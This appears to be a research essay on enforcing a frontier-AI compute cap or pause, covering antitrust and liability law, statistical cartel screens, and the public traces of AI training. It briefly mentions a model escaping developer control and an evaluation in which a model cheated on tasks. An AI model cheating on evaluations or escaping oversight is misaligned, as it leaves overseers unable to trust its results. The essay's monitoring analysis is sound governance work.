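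Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill that Anthropic has also drafted. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Outside evaluation would thus be a legal duty rather than a pledge. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A lab that had exceeded a cap by 30% could easily argue that its model posed no such risk.

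### Lying about compliance

A lab that breaks a pact may be easier to punish for falsely claiming to comply than for the breach itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an agency order that forbids further deception, and violating that order carries civil penalties.

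Customers can sue too. In November, a federal magistrate judge let part of a lawsuit against Anthropic proceed over its claim that premium plans provided "5x or 20x more usage" than cheaper ones, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The case is not about safety, and the judge has not decided whether the claim was false, but it shows that a court may take a specific number in an AI company's marketing seriously. Unlike "we take safety seriously", the statement "We train no model above 10²⁷ operations" is similarly specific.

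Damages would probably be modest, because subscribers buy a chatbot mainly for what it does. A million customers who each paid $200 a month for a year would have paid $2.4 billion in total. If a judge attributed 5% of the price to the safety promise, they would recover $120 million.

Investors could lose much more. If news of a breach cut the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 2%, shareholders would lose $28 billion. Normally, only those who bought shares while a false statement about the pact was inflating the price could sue, and settlements tend to recover a small part of investors' losses. Even so, shareholder lawsuits might be a bigger threat to a listed lab than any American AI statute. A lab that never told investors about the pact, or described it only vaguely, would be much safer from these suits.

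### Why a court may refuse to enforce the pact

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few types, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, without hearing any justification.

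A compute cap or a joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, because the labs would be promising each other to develop and sell less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) shows how much the legal risk depends on the design. It uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a safety test, and others working on similar models pause too. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a formal commitment, a court might condemn it per se. A middle version, in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

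Felstead's most important point is that the parts of a pact that deter cheating (commitments, notices, verification and penalties) also help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A bond contract, for example, would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff. Labs that only exchanged vague statements of support would be harder to sue, but they could also cheat more easily.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Holland & Knight also cite a 1990 case in which a group of lawyers refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised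 the lawyers' fees. The lawyers said that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

Frontier AI differs from both cases because most of the people a dangerous model might harm would never have bought anything from the lab, whereas the engineers' customers could check a firm's reputation and pay more for careful work. Felstead accepts that a court might therefore be more lenient towards pauses that depend on monitored tests. The wording would matter as well. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that leaves each lab free to set its own timetable. The joint investment would be much safer in court, but it wouldn't limit what any lab builds.

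This uncertainty helps the defector, because a lab that had just lost an $11 billion bond would have good reason to argue that the pact was illegal and demand the money back. American courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so the compliant labs might have to defend the legality of the whole pact before they could punish anyone for breaking it. If the lab thought this argument had a one-in-three chance of success, the expected penalty would fall by a third, and the bond would have to grow from $11 billion to about $16 billion to compensate.

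Labs that comply with a pact could also owe damages, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If a six-month delay made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 20 million customers, their losses would be $120 million, and the labs would owe $360 million. Felstead adds that state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

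On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mostly through Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other leaders' public replies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July letter signed by lab employees as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down alone.

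The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its part of the dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, so it is little evidence of whether the alleged agreement exists or would be illegal.

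The plaintiffs would first have trouble proving an agreement because the public replies were vague. They must also show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation through its default search deals. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that a Michigan court also rejected the state's claim that oil companies had reduced innovation by conspiring to delay renewable energy, because it found too little legal support for the claim.

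A real pact would make both problems easier for plaintiffs to solve. The signed text would prove the agreement. If a lab had held back a finished model for six months because of the pact, the lab's own test results could show what customers had missed.

Passing information between labs through an auditor might not remove the risk either. In July, a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had used the same pricing software. According to Legal 500, the judges gave weight to claims that each casino knew its competitors were supplying private data to the software. But another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit in 2025, and its decisions bind the Californian court hearing the slowdown case. Prices and room bookings are also more central to antitrust law than totals of computing power. Still, labs would be wise to send the auditor only what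 it needs to check the pact.

In November, four non-profit groups sued the same companies and Meta in a California state court for the opposite reason. They want a judge to stop the labs from developing or releasing new models, Tom's Guide reports. They sued under California's unfair competition law, so winning would not make a private slowdown legal under the Sherman Act. But a court order to stop would bind each lab without any agreement between them.

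### Reporting the pact itself for leniency

If a pact might be an illegal cartel, a lab that regretted joining could report it to the Justice Department under the leniency programme, seeking immunity for itself and leaving its rivals open to prosecution. A company convicted under Section 1 can be fined $100 million or more, and an executive can face up to ten years in prison.

Leniency would be very hard to get for a pact that the labs had published. Prosecutors would already know about it from the newspapers, which rules out Type A leniency. A text signed by five chief executives would also supply much of the evidence for a conviction, which could rule out Type B.

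Immunity from prosecution would also be worth little. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for plain cartel offences such as price fixing, bid rigging and market sharing. If an open safety pact carried a 1% chance of a $100 million fine, immunity would save the lab $1 million on average. Civil suits are the greater danger, and leniency reduces damages only for a company that has obtained it for a criminal offence. A lab with no criminal offence to confess would still owe its customers triple damages if it lost such a suit.

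If executives met to discuss a public pause and secretly agreed not to cut subscription prices while it lasted, the secret agreement would be ordinary price fixing. Each lab could give evidence against the others, so each would have a reason to report first. A secret agreement to delay models, which each lab presented to the public as its own decision, would fall between price fixing and the public pact. Prosecutors might treat it as a crime because the labs had hidden it, even if they would have left the same agreement alone had the labs published it.

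A secret side deal to fix prices would also give a defector a way to protect itself. If the other labs tried to claim its bond, it could threaten to confess the price fixing and take the only full immunity. The others might then let it keep both the bond and the forbidden model. The threat would be nearly empty if the pact were published and there were no side deal. The members would therefore be safer if they published the rules and let the Justice Department see the confidential records of their meetings.

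### The case for a safe harbour, and what it might shelter

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from some or all antitrust liability. Without one, cautious lawyers may advise labs against cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead suggests starting with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which ensures that courts judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as a pause would. Felstead would have Congress allow such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce a risk, through an open, temporary and reviewable process. A newly discovered dangerous ability could trigger the protection, but a general wish to slow down would not be enough.

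Federal agencies could act sooner but offer less protection. Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the Department gives its view of a particular plan. The Department and the FTC could also issue new guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that guidance governs only how the agencies use their discretion. Courts may find the guidance persuasive, but customers and states could still sue. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a useful model for sharing warnings about attacks, but it doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development.

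A similarly narrow bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg's source said that senators had added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The bill could help labs warn each other about a dangerous model, but it wouldn't protect a promise not to train one.

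The companies disagree about how much protection from antitrust law they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He may well be right, since those talks seem to concern cooperation on safety rather than limits on development. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

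Opponents fear that an exemption would shelter ordinary collusion. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

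The antitrust concern is reasonable, because a safety pact and a cartel could contain the same terms. Suppose five labs each planned to spend $3 billion on a new model, mainly to stop the others from taking their customers. If all five agreed to wait a year, they would postpone $15 billion in spending and could keep charging the same prices for their old models. The delay might also make the world safer, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether safety or profit was the stronger motive. A cap that applied equally to newcomers could keep them from ever catching up.

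Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, the Division's current head, has offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Their view is convincing for shared tests and warnings about threats, but much less so for a binding cap with an $11 billion bond, the kind of pact that would give a lab a real reason to confess.

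A safe harbour could reduce the risk of collusion by protecting only terms that the government had approved in advance, for a fixed period. It could exclude discussion of prices, customers or wages, and require labs to give antitrust officials the minutes of every meeting. Labs that went beyond the approved terms would lose the protection and face triple damages again. Officials would still have to judge whether a cap was stricter than safety required, and they would depend partly on technical advice from the companies that stood to benefit.

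Congress could avoid most of this by ordering developers to stop when a model crossed a defined danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term. In September, President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he wouldn't sign a bill with new AI rules.

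## How statistical screens find cartels in prices and bids

Statistical screens check prices, bids or market shares for traces of an offence, so unlike amnesty and rewards, they can work even if nobody who knows about the offence reports it. They can also support leniency by raising the risk of detection. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) cites the fall in leniency applications as one reason for growing interest in screens.

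### Risky markets and suspicious conduct

Structural screens identify markets in which a cartel would be easy to form and maintain. The warning signs include few sellers, high barriers to entry, standard products, steady demand and little innovation. Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway, uses such a screen on its supply markets and requires suppliers in the riskiest ones to run antitrust compliance programmes. But many markets without cartels share these features. A region may have only three cement makers because plants are expensive, and a structural screen would flag them even if they had never discussed prices.

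Behavioural screens look for conduct that fits collusion better than competition. For example, market shares may barely move for years, or the winner of a tender may keep hiring the losers as subcontractors. An authority can use a structural screen to choose a market and then run behavioural screens on the firms in it. Members of a safety pact already know which labs to watch, so only behavioural screens could add much to what they know.

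### The spread of bids in two tenders

One of the simplest behavioural screens uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids in a tender divided by their mean. Suppose five firms bid 100, 106, 111, 117 and 126 to repair a road. The mean is 112 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the coefficient is about 9%. For a similar road nearby, the bids are 118, 121, 122, 123 and 126. Their mean is 122 and the standard deviation is about 2.9, so the coefficient is about 2.4%.

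Honest bids differ because firms have different costs. One may have idle machines near the site, while another would have to hire a crew. In a rigged tender, the losers don't need to work out their own costs. They can add a little to the chosen winner's price, enough to lose without looking absurd. *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a paper on public procurement by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a demolition firm that sent a rival its pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". The firm told another rival to go 10% to 12% above.

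Honest bids can bunch too, because firms may buy asphalt at the same price, get quotes from the same subcontractor or aim just below the buyer's published budget. A simple, standard job also leaves less room for differences in cost than an unusual one.

The coefficient also misses some rigged tenders. If the demolition firm bid 100 and its rivals bid 109 and 111 as instructed, the coefficient would be about 5.5%, which might not stand out. Another measure, relative distance, divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. It is about 6.4 here, compared with 0.7 in the first road tender and 1.4 in the second. A high value means that the losing bids are close together and far from the winning bid, as they would be if the losers were deliberately bidding too high to win.

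An honest outsider can also hide a cartel. If a firm outside the cartel had bid 100 instead of the 118 in the second road tender, the coefficient would have been about 8.8%, almost the same as in the first. A cartel that knows about the screen can also spread out its bids. Raising each of the five bids in the first tender by 18% gives 118, 125, 131, 138 and 149. The coefficient stays at 9%, because the mean and the standard deviation both rise by 18%.

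### What researchers found in bids and prices

Information about costs can expose phony bids even when their spread looks normal. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied auctions for state highway contracts on Long Island. On most jobs, several members of a bidding ring submitted bids, but only one bid was serious and the rest were phony higher bids. Porter and Zona had measures related to each firm's costs, such as how much other work it had taken on. These measures helped explain the ranking of bids from firms outside the ring, but not the ranking of the ring's higher bids. The comparison was possible only because some firms had stayed out of the ring.

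*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) relied on a much cruder pattern in share prices. Dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock market, used to quote prices in eighths of a dollar. Of the 100 actively traded shares in the study, 70, including Apple, had almost no quotes in odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Without those quotes, the gap between the best buying and selling prices could not fall below $0.25. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, rather than $125.

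Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on the 27th, and the average gap fell by nearly 50%. Such a sudden change is hard to explain by costs. But other economists argued that the quotes need not have come from a conspiracy. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to chosen dealers, who then have little reason to offer a better price. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showed that competition doesn't necessarily push the gap down to dealers' costs when prices can move only in fixed steps. The missing quotes were a good reason to investigate, but they could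 not show whether the dealers had made an agreement.

Unusually stable prices can also be a sign of collusion. A cartel may keep its price fixed when costs change, because each new price requires talks that could fail or leave evidence. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005) compared the prices the US military paid for frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. The average price fell by 16%, while its standard deviation rose by more than 200%. They then searched for groups of petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, with unusually stable prices between 1996 and 2002, but found none. The stations may have been competing, or the pattern from one fish cartel may not apply to petrol.

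The Swiss competition authority used screens to open a case. It first applied two screens, the coefficient of variation and relative distance, to road-building tenders in See-Gaster, a district in the canton of St Gallen. The results were inconclusive, perhaps because the cartel had rigged only some of the tenders. So the authority's economists looked for firms that often bid together in the tenders that seemed suspicious on both screens. They also checked where these firms worked and whether they seemed to take turns winning. The authority opened an investigation in April 2013 and found evidence in dawn raids. In 2016, it fined eight firms a total of about 5 million Swiss francs.

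Martin Huber and David Imhof (2019) then combined seven such measures using machine learning. Their data covered 584 Swiss construction tenders, some from when four cartels were active and some from after they had ended. They trained their models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The models classified more than 80% of tenders correctly, even without the two most informative measures, but the success rate differed between rigged and honest tenders. An authority can reduce false flags by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more cartels.

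With Hannes Wallimann, they later accounted for honest outsiders by applying the measures to every group of three or four bids in a tender. The road tender with the outsider's bid of 100 has 15 such groups. One is made up of the four cartel bids, and its coefficient of variation is about 1.8%. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) applied a similar idea to groups of firms, using Swiss, Japanese and Italian data.

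A model trained in one country may work badly in another. In *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022) correctly classified 88% to 97% of tenders when they trained and tested their models on a cartel in Okinawa, Japan. Accuracy fell when they trained the models on Japanese tenders and tested them on Swiss ones, or the reverse. According to the OECD, one reason was that rigged Swiss tenders had about the same coefficient of variation as honest Japanese ones.

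Sylvain Chassang and colleagues looked for a test that depends less on what is normal in a particular market. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), they found that winning bids in Japanese procurement auctions were often isolated, with strangely few losing bids just above them. Suppose a firm with costs of 90 wins many auctions at 100, and no rival ever bids between 100 and 102. The firm could have bid just under 102 each time, won the same auctions and earned almost 12 on each instead of 10. It would have gained from the higher bid even if it had kept only slightly more than about 83% of its wins. A competing firm wouldn't keep giving up that money, whatever its costs or its knowledge of its rivals.

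The test therefore holds under a very broad range of competitive models. It also needs only the bids, which is useful because procurement records rarely describe each project or firm in detail, as the Finnish competition authority's working paper *Detecting collusion from Nordic procurement auctions* (2023) notes. A cartel could pass the test by placing its losing bids just above the winning one, but the bids would then be close together and might fail a variance screen. A cartel that placed one losing bid close to the winning bid and scattered the others might pass both.

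### How authorities use screens now

Authorities in several countries run screens on public tenders, and some have linked their screens to particular cases. The CMA and the OECD describe most of these programmes. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field?* includes a statement by the head of Spain's competition authority about its programme.

| Country | Screening tool | Cases linked to screening or tender data |
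|---|---|---|
| South Korea | BRIAS, in use since 2006 | 16 that led to sanctions between 2007 and 2021 |
| Switzerland | Screens for road-building tenders | See-Gaster |
| Brazil | Cérebro ("the brain") | Firefighting services (14 companies) and engineering works (16 companies) |
| Portugal | Screen-IT, in the final phase of development | Security services and high-voltage cables |
| Spain | BRAVA | Some that led to sanctions, number not given |
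| United Kingdom | BRIT | Leads from pilots with government departments |

The named cases total about 20, but screens may not have started all of them. The CMA says that BRIAS helped to identify 10 cases over the past eight years, while the OECD counts 13 cases from 2018 to 2021 in which the Korean authority used BRIAS. The counts may differ because an authority can use a screen in a case that began with a complaint. The Portuguese authority uncovered both cartels after getting access to the national tender database, but the CMA doesn't say that the data provided the first lead.

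The Brazilian firefighting case shows how hard it is to tell whether screening started an investigation. The CMA says that information from Cérebro led to the investigation. The OECD describes what appears to be the same case, but says it began when procurement officials noticed that two bidders had given the same email address. The authority ran its screens only after that, and they helped it identify other firms and obtain a search warrant. See-Gaster more clearly began with statistics.

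Leniency has probably produced many more cases than screening, since authorities receive hundreds of leniency applications a year. The comparison is rough, because several applications can concern one cartel and authorities keep some of their screening secret.

Brazil's competition authority has also used a screen to sort complaints. It received many accusations that petrol stations were fixing prices, so it checked whether profit margins in each city had risen while prices grew more uniform, and whether margins had moved differently from those in the rest of the state. It could then reject groundless complaints and concentrate on a few suspicious cities. Screens could likewise help the enforcers of a safety pact sort accusations between rival labs, even if the screens were too weak to find breaches without a tip.

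Use of screens is likely to grow. Spain's authority is developing ATENEA, an AI agent that will interpret the tenders that BRAVA flags. In June 2026, Germany's economy ministry adopted a draft law that would let the cartel office screen procurement data without prior suspicion. Ireland's authority said in July that it expected a law on such screening by the end of the year, according to MLex's *Irish law enabling procurement-data screening expected this year, watchdog says* (2026).

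### Known cartels and unknown ones

BRAVA classifies at least 90% of cases correctly, according to figures from the Spanish authority that the CMA cites. Like the Swiss results, this figure measures how well a model classifies tenders whose status researchers think they already know, not how many new cartels it will find.

Research cited by the CMA suggests that authorities discover fewer than one in five cartels. The rest may have avoided discovery because they rig bids more carefully, so a model trained on known cartels may learn the patterns left by careless ones. Some known cartels were also unusually thorough, which left a clearer pattern than most cartels would. Part of Huber and Imhof's data comes from a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino that included every firm and rigged all bids for five years.

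In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) tested screens on 73 proven cartels in seven European countries, then applied the resulting model to about 3.3 million contracts whose status they didn't know. According to the CMA, around a third showed patterns associated with collusion. That is about 1.1 million contracts, far more than any authority could investigate. The CMA assumes that bid rigging affects 2% to 5% of British public procurement, and it calls that assumption conservative. The countries differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the flagged contracts were honest. How many were honest depends on the base rate, which is how common collusion is among all contracts.

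Korea had a similar problem in practice with BRIAS, which gave so many tenders a high score that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. The authority had to improve the system. Britain's CMA had a different problem with Screening for Cartels, an app it launched in 2017 for public buyers to run on their own tenders. Each copy held only one buyer's data, so the CMA could not use the combined results to improve the tests or their weights. It withdrew the app in 2020.

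To test fairly whether a screen discovers cartels, authorities would need to investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged tenders and count the cartels in each. They can seldom do this, because it would mean searching firms they had no reason to suspect.

Cartels can also change their behaviour once they know about a screen, so many authorities keep their methods secret. Others publicise their screens to frighten cartels into stopping or confessing. In slides on their variance screen, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor say that a good screen should be costly to avoid even if firms know how it works. Having to disguise every bid may make collusion harder to organise, and a cartel can hide completely only by not raising prices at all. But a screen does little to deter a cartel that can evade it just by spreading out its bids.

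### What made these screens possible

Public procurement produces many similar tenders, and averaging over them reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the coefficient of variation of bids in honest road tenders averages 9%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from one tender to the next. A single tender at 7% would not be unusual. If the same firms averaged 7% over 25 independent tenders, they would be more than three standard errors below normal, which is unlikely to be luck. A frontier lab that did five large training runs a year would take five years to produce 25 observations, and the runs would probably be much less alike than the tenders.

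The records must also include the details a screen tests, such as losing bids. Britain publishes the winners of its tenders but doesn't collect losing bids centrally, and the CMA considers this the main obstacle to screening across the public sector. A list of winners can't show that four losing bids were suspiciously close together. Portugal has required electronic procurement since 2008, so its competition authority has a central database of bidders, bids and prices.

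Investigators also need to know what competition looks like in the market they are studying. Porter and Zona could compare the ring with honest firms, and the perch study could compare prices before and after the conspiracy collapsed. Without such a benchmark, investigators can't tell whether a coefficient of 2.4% is alarming or normal. Known cartels let them check which measures work and train a model on real examples. A country without past cases could use foreign ones, but the Okinawa results suggest the model might then be less accurate.

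Finally, an authority needs the power to find out whether a flag is right. Mexico's authority fined four drug companies largely on the basis of screens, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015, but such cases are rare. Most authorities use a flag to justify a search for messages, spreadsheets and witnesses. The European Commission, for example, used AI to search hundreds of thousands of public statements and earnings calls for signs that tyre makers were signalling future prices to each other. After staff reviewed the results, it raided Michelin and other companies in January 2024.

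Michelin challenged the raid in court. McCann FitzGerald reports that the judges upheld it for the main period under suspicion but annulled it for an earlier period, because the screening had not produced serious enough evidence for those years. The Commission did not need Michelin's consent for the raid, but the members of a private pact could search a lab only if the lab had agreed in advance or a statute required it to admit them.

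## What AI development shows to outsiders

Procurement screens use records that public buyers have to keep anyway. Nobody keeps comparable public records of training runs, so anyone screening the frontier labs has to start from the traces they leave as they build, buy, hire and publish. Some are easy to get. An analyst can buy satellite photographs of a data centre, read a company's quarterly accounts and test a new model on the day it comes out. But most of these traces show how much computing power a lab has or how good its products are, while a pact would restrict how the lab uses that computing power before it releases a product.

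| Trace | When outsiders get it | Main source of error | How a lab could hide or distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Images every few days; permits months before a site opens | Spare or unused equipment | Rent space in other companies' buildings |
| Power use | Seldom for a single site | Unknown efficiency and purpose | Generate power on site; mix forbidden work with ordinary work |
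| Chip purchases and accounts | Quarterly, some weeks late | Totals that cover many uses | Rent chips through a cloud provider |
| Hiring | Daily | Vague job titles | Recruit privately or move existing staff |
| Research papers | Months or years after the work | Selective publication | Stop publishing |
| Release dates | At once, but months after training | Delays for commercial reasons | Wait before releasing |
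| Benchmark scores | Days or weeks after release | Different test conditions | Release a weaker version |
| Behaviour of public models | Any time after release | Differences between public and internal versions | Block revealing requests |
| Safety documents | Usually at release | Vague or missing detail | Leave out failed tests |

### Buildings, power and money

Analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity by counting its cooling units, accurately enough to tell a large site from a small one. Suppose a site has 70 units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and each AI chip, with the equipment around it, gives off 1.4 kilowatts. The site could hold 100,000 chips. If a fifth of the units are spares, it could hold 80,000.

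Researchers disagree about how much a pact could rely on satellite and infrared images. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask, but they also describe defeating it by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement to their main methods, which rely on the chips themselves, on devices attached to the chips, and on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because chips come from a narrow supply chain.

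The papers also point out that several sites can train one model together. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would match the 100,000-chip cluster, with some loss of efficiency, and each would need only about 7 megawatts. The papers mostly concern hostile states. An American lab would have less reason to hide a building, since it could hide the forbidden run inside a publicly known one.

Power use is closer to what a compute cap limits. Wasil and colleagues think an observer who could measure the energy reaching a site could estimate the operations performed there, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The 100,000-chip cluster performs about 10²⁶ operations in a month if its software keeps the chips as busy as the earlier example assumed. At half that rate the total is 5 × 10²⁵, and at one and a half times the rate it is 1.6 × 10²⁶. Even an outsider who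 could read the electricity meter perfectly might not know which total was right.

Determining what the computing was for is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, a lab declares 9 × 10²⁶ operations under a cap of 10²⁷ and leaves out another 4 × 10²⁶. If the lab has a million such chips, the undeclared operations take all of them less than 12 days, or about 3% of the year. The lab uses the chips for the rest of the year to answer customers' questions, run small experiments and train permitted models. Even an outsider who knew the lab's total computing to within 3% would still have to work out what the chips were doing in those 12 days.

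Listed companies report their spending on equipment every quarter, but a dollar total is a poor guide to how many chips they bought. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, $10 billion buys 320,000 chips, or 192,000 if buildings and other equipment take 40% of the money. Labs also rent computing, and the spending then appears in a cloud provider's accounts, mixed with its spending on other customers.

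The text of a filing can be more useful than its numbers. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic's investor prospectus says the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That is a fairly plain warning not to treat Amodei's essay as a commitment.

### Staff, papers and release dates

If a lab advertises for fifty engineers to run large training jobs, it probably plans to run some, but the advertisements won't show whether those jobs will stay under a cap. Hiring will also become a weaker signal as AI agents take over research work, and anyone monitoring a pact that limits automated research would need to detect that shift.

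Research papers are also weak evidence of what a lab is doing, because the lab decides which results to publish and when. It may publish nothing simply to protect commercial secrets. If a lab stops writing about a method, it may have abandoned the method or found that it works extremely well.

Release dates are exact, so they are more promising evidence of work during a pause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. If safety tests take another two months, a model trained from scratch after a pause should appear at least five months after it ends. A much larger model released after six weeks would need explaining. But the lab could say that it had finished training before the pause, or it could wait until the fifth month to release the model.

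Outsiders could ask a model about events that happened during a pause. If it can describe them accurately, it must have received data from that period. This might expose a careless lab, but the recent facts could also have come from permitted updates or a search tool, and a careful lab would leave recent material out of its training data.

### Why a strong model doesn't prove a large training run

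Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, are the most abundant public data on the labs. But a better score doesn't always come from a bigger training run, so outsiders can't reliably infer training compute from scores. The research group Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than the older, less capable GPT-4.5.

Labs also learn to get more from the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs. If the two gains multiply, a developer using the 2025 data and design needed about a 44th of the compute required with the 2019 versions.

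Frontier labs may have gained more than this, because some methods work better at larger scales and Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-millionth of a 10²⁷ cap. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Outsiders can't afford to repeat the larger experiment, so Davidson asks AI companies to publish their own data on algorithmic progress.

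In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a very wide range for how fast algorithms improve, and that uncertainty could easily hide a breach. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year. The lab in the example used 1.44 times the compute it declared, so its model would be two to four months ahead of what the declared run should have produced, a lead an honest lab could also get from one good idea.

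The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines benchmarks into a single index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 on it, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, that interval covers more than five months of progress, which is longer than the advantage the lab gained by cheating.

Some measures depend even more on the testers' judgment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. If horizons double every four months, that 25-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

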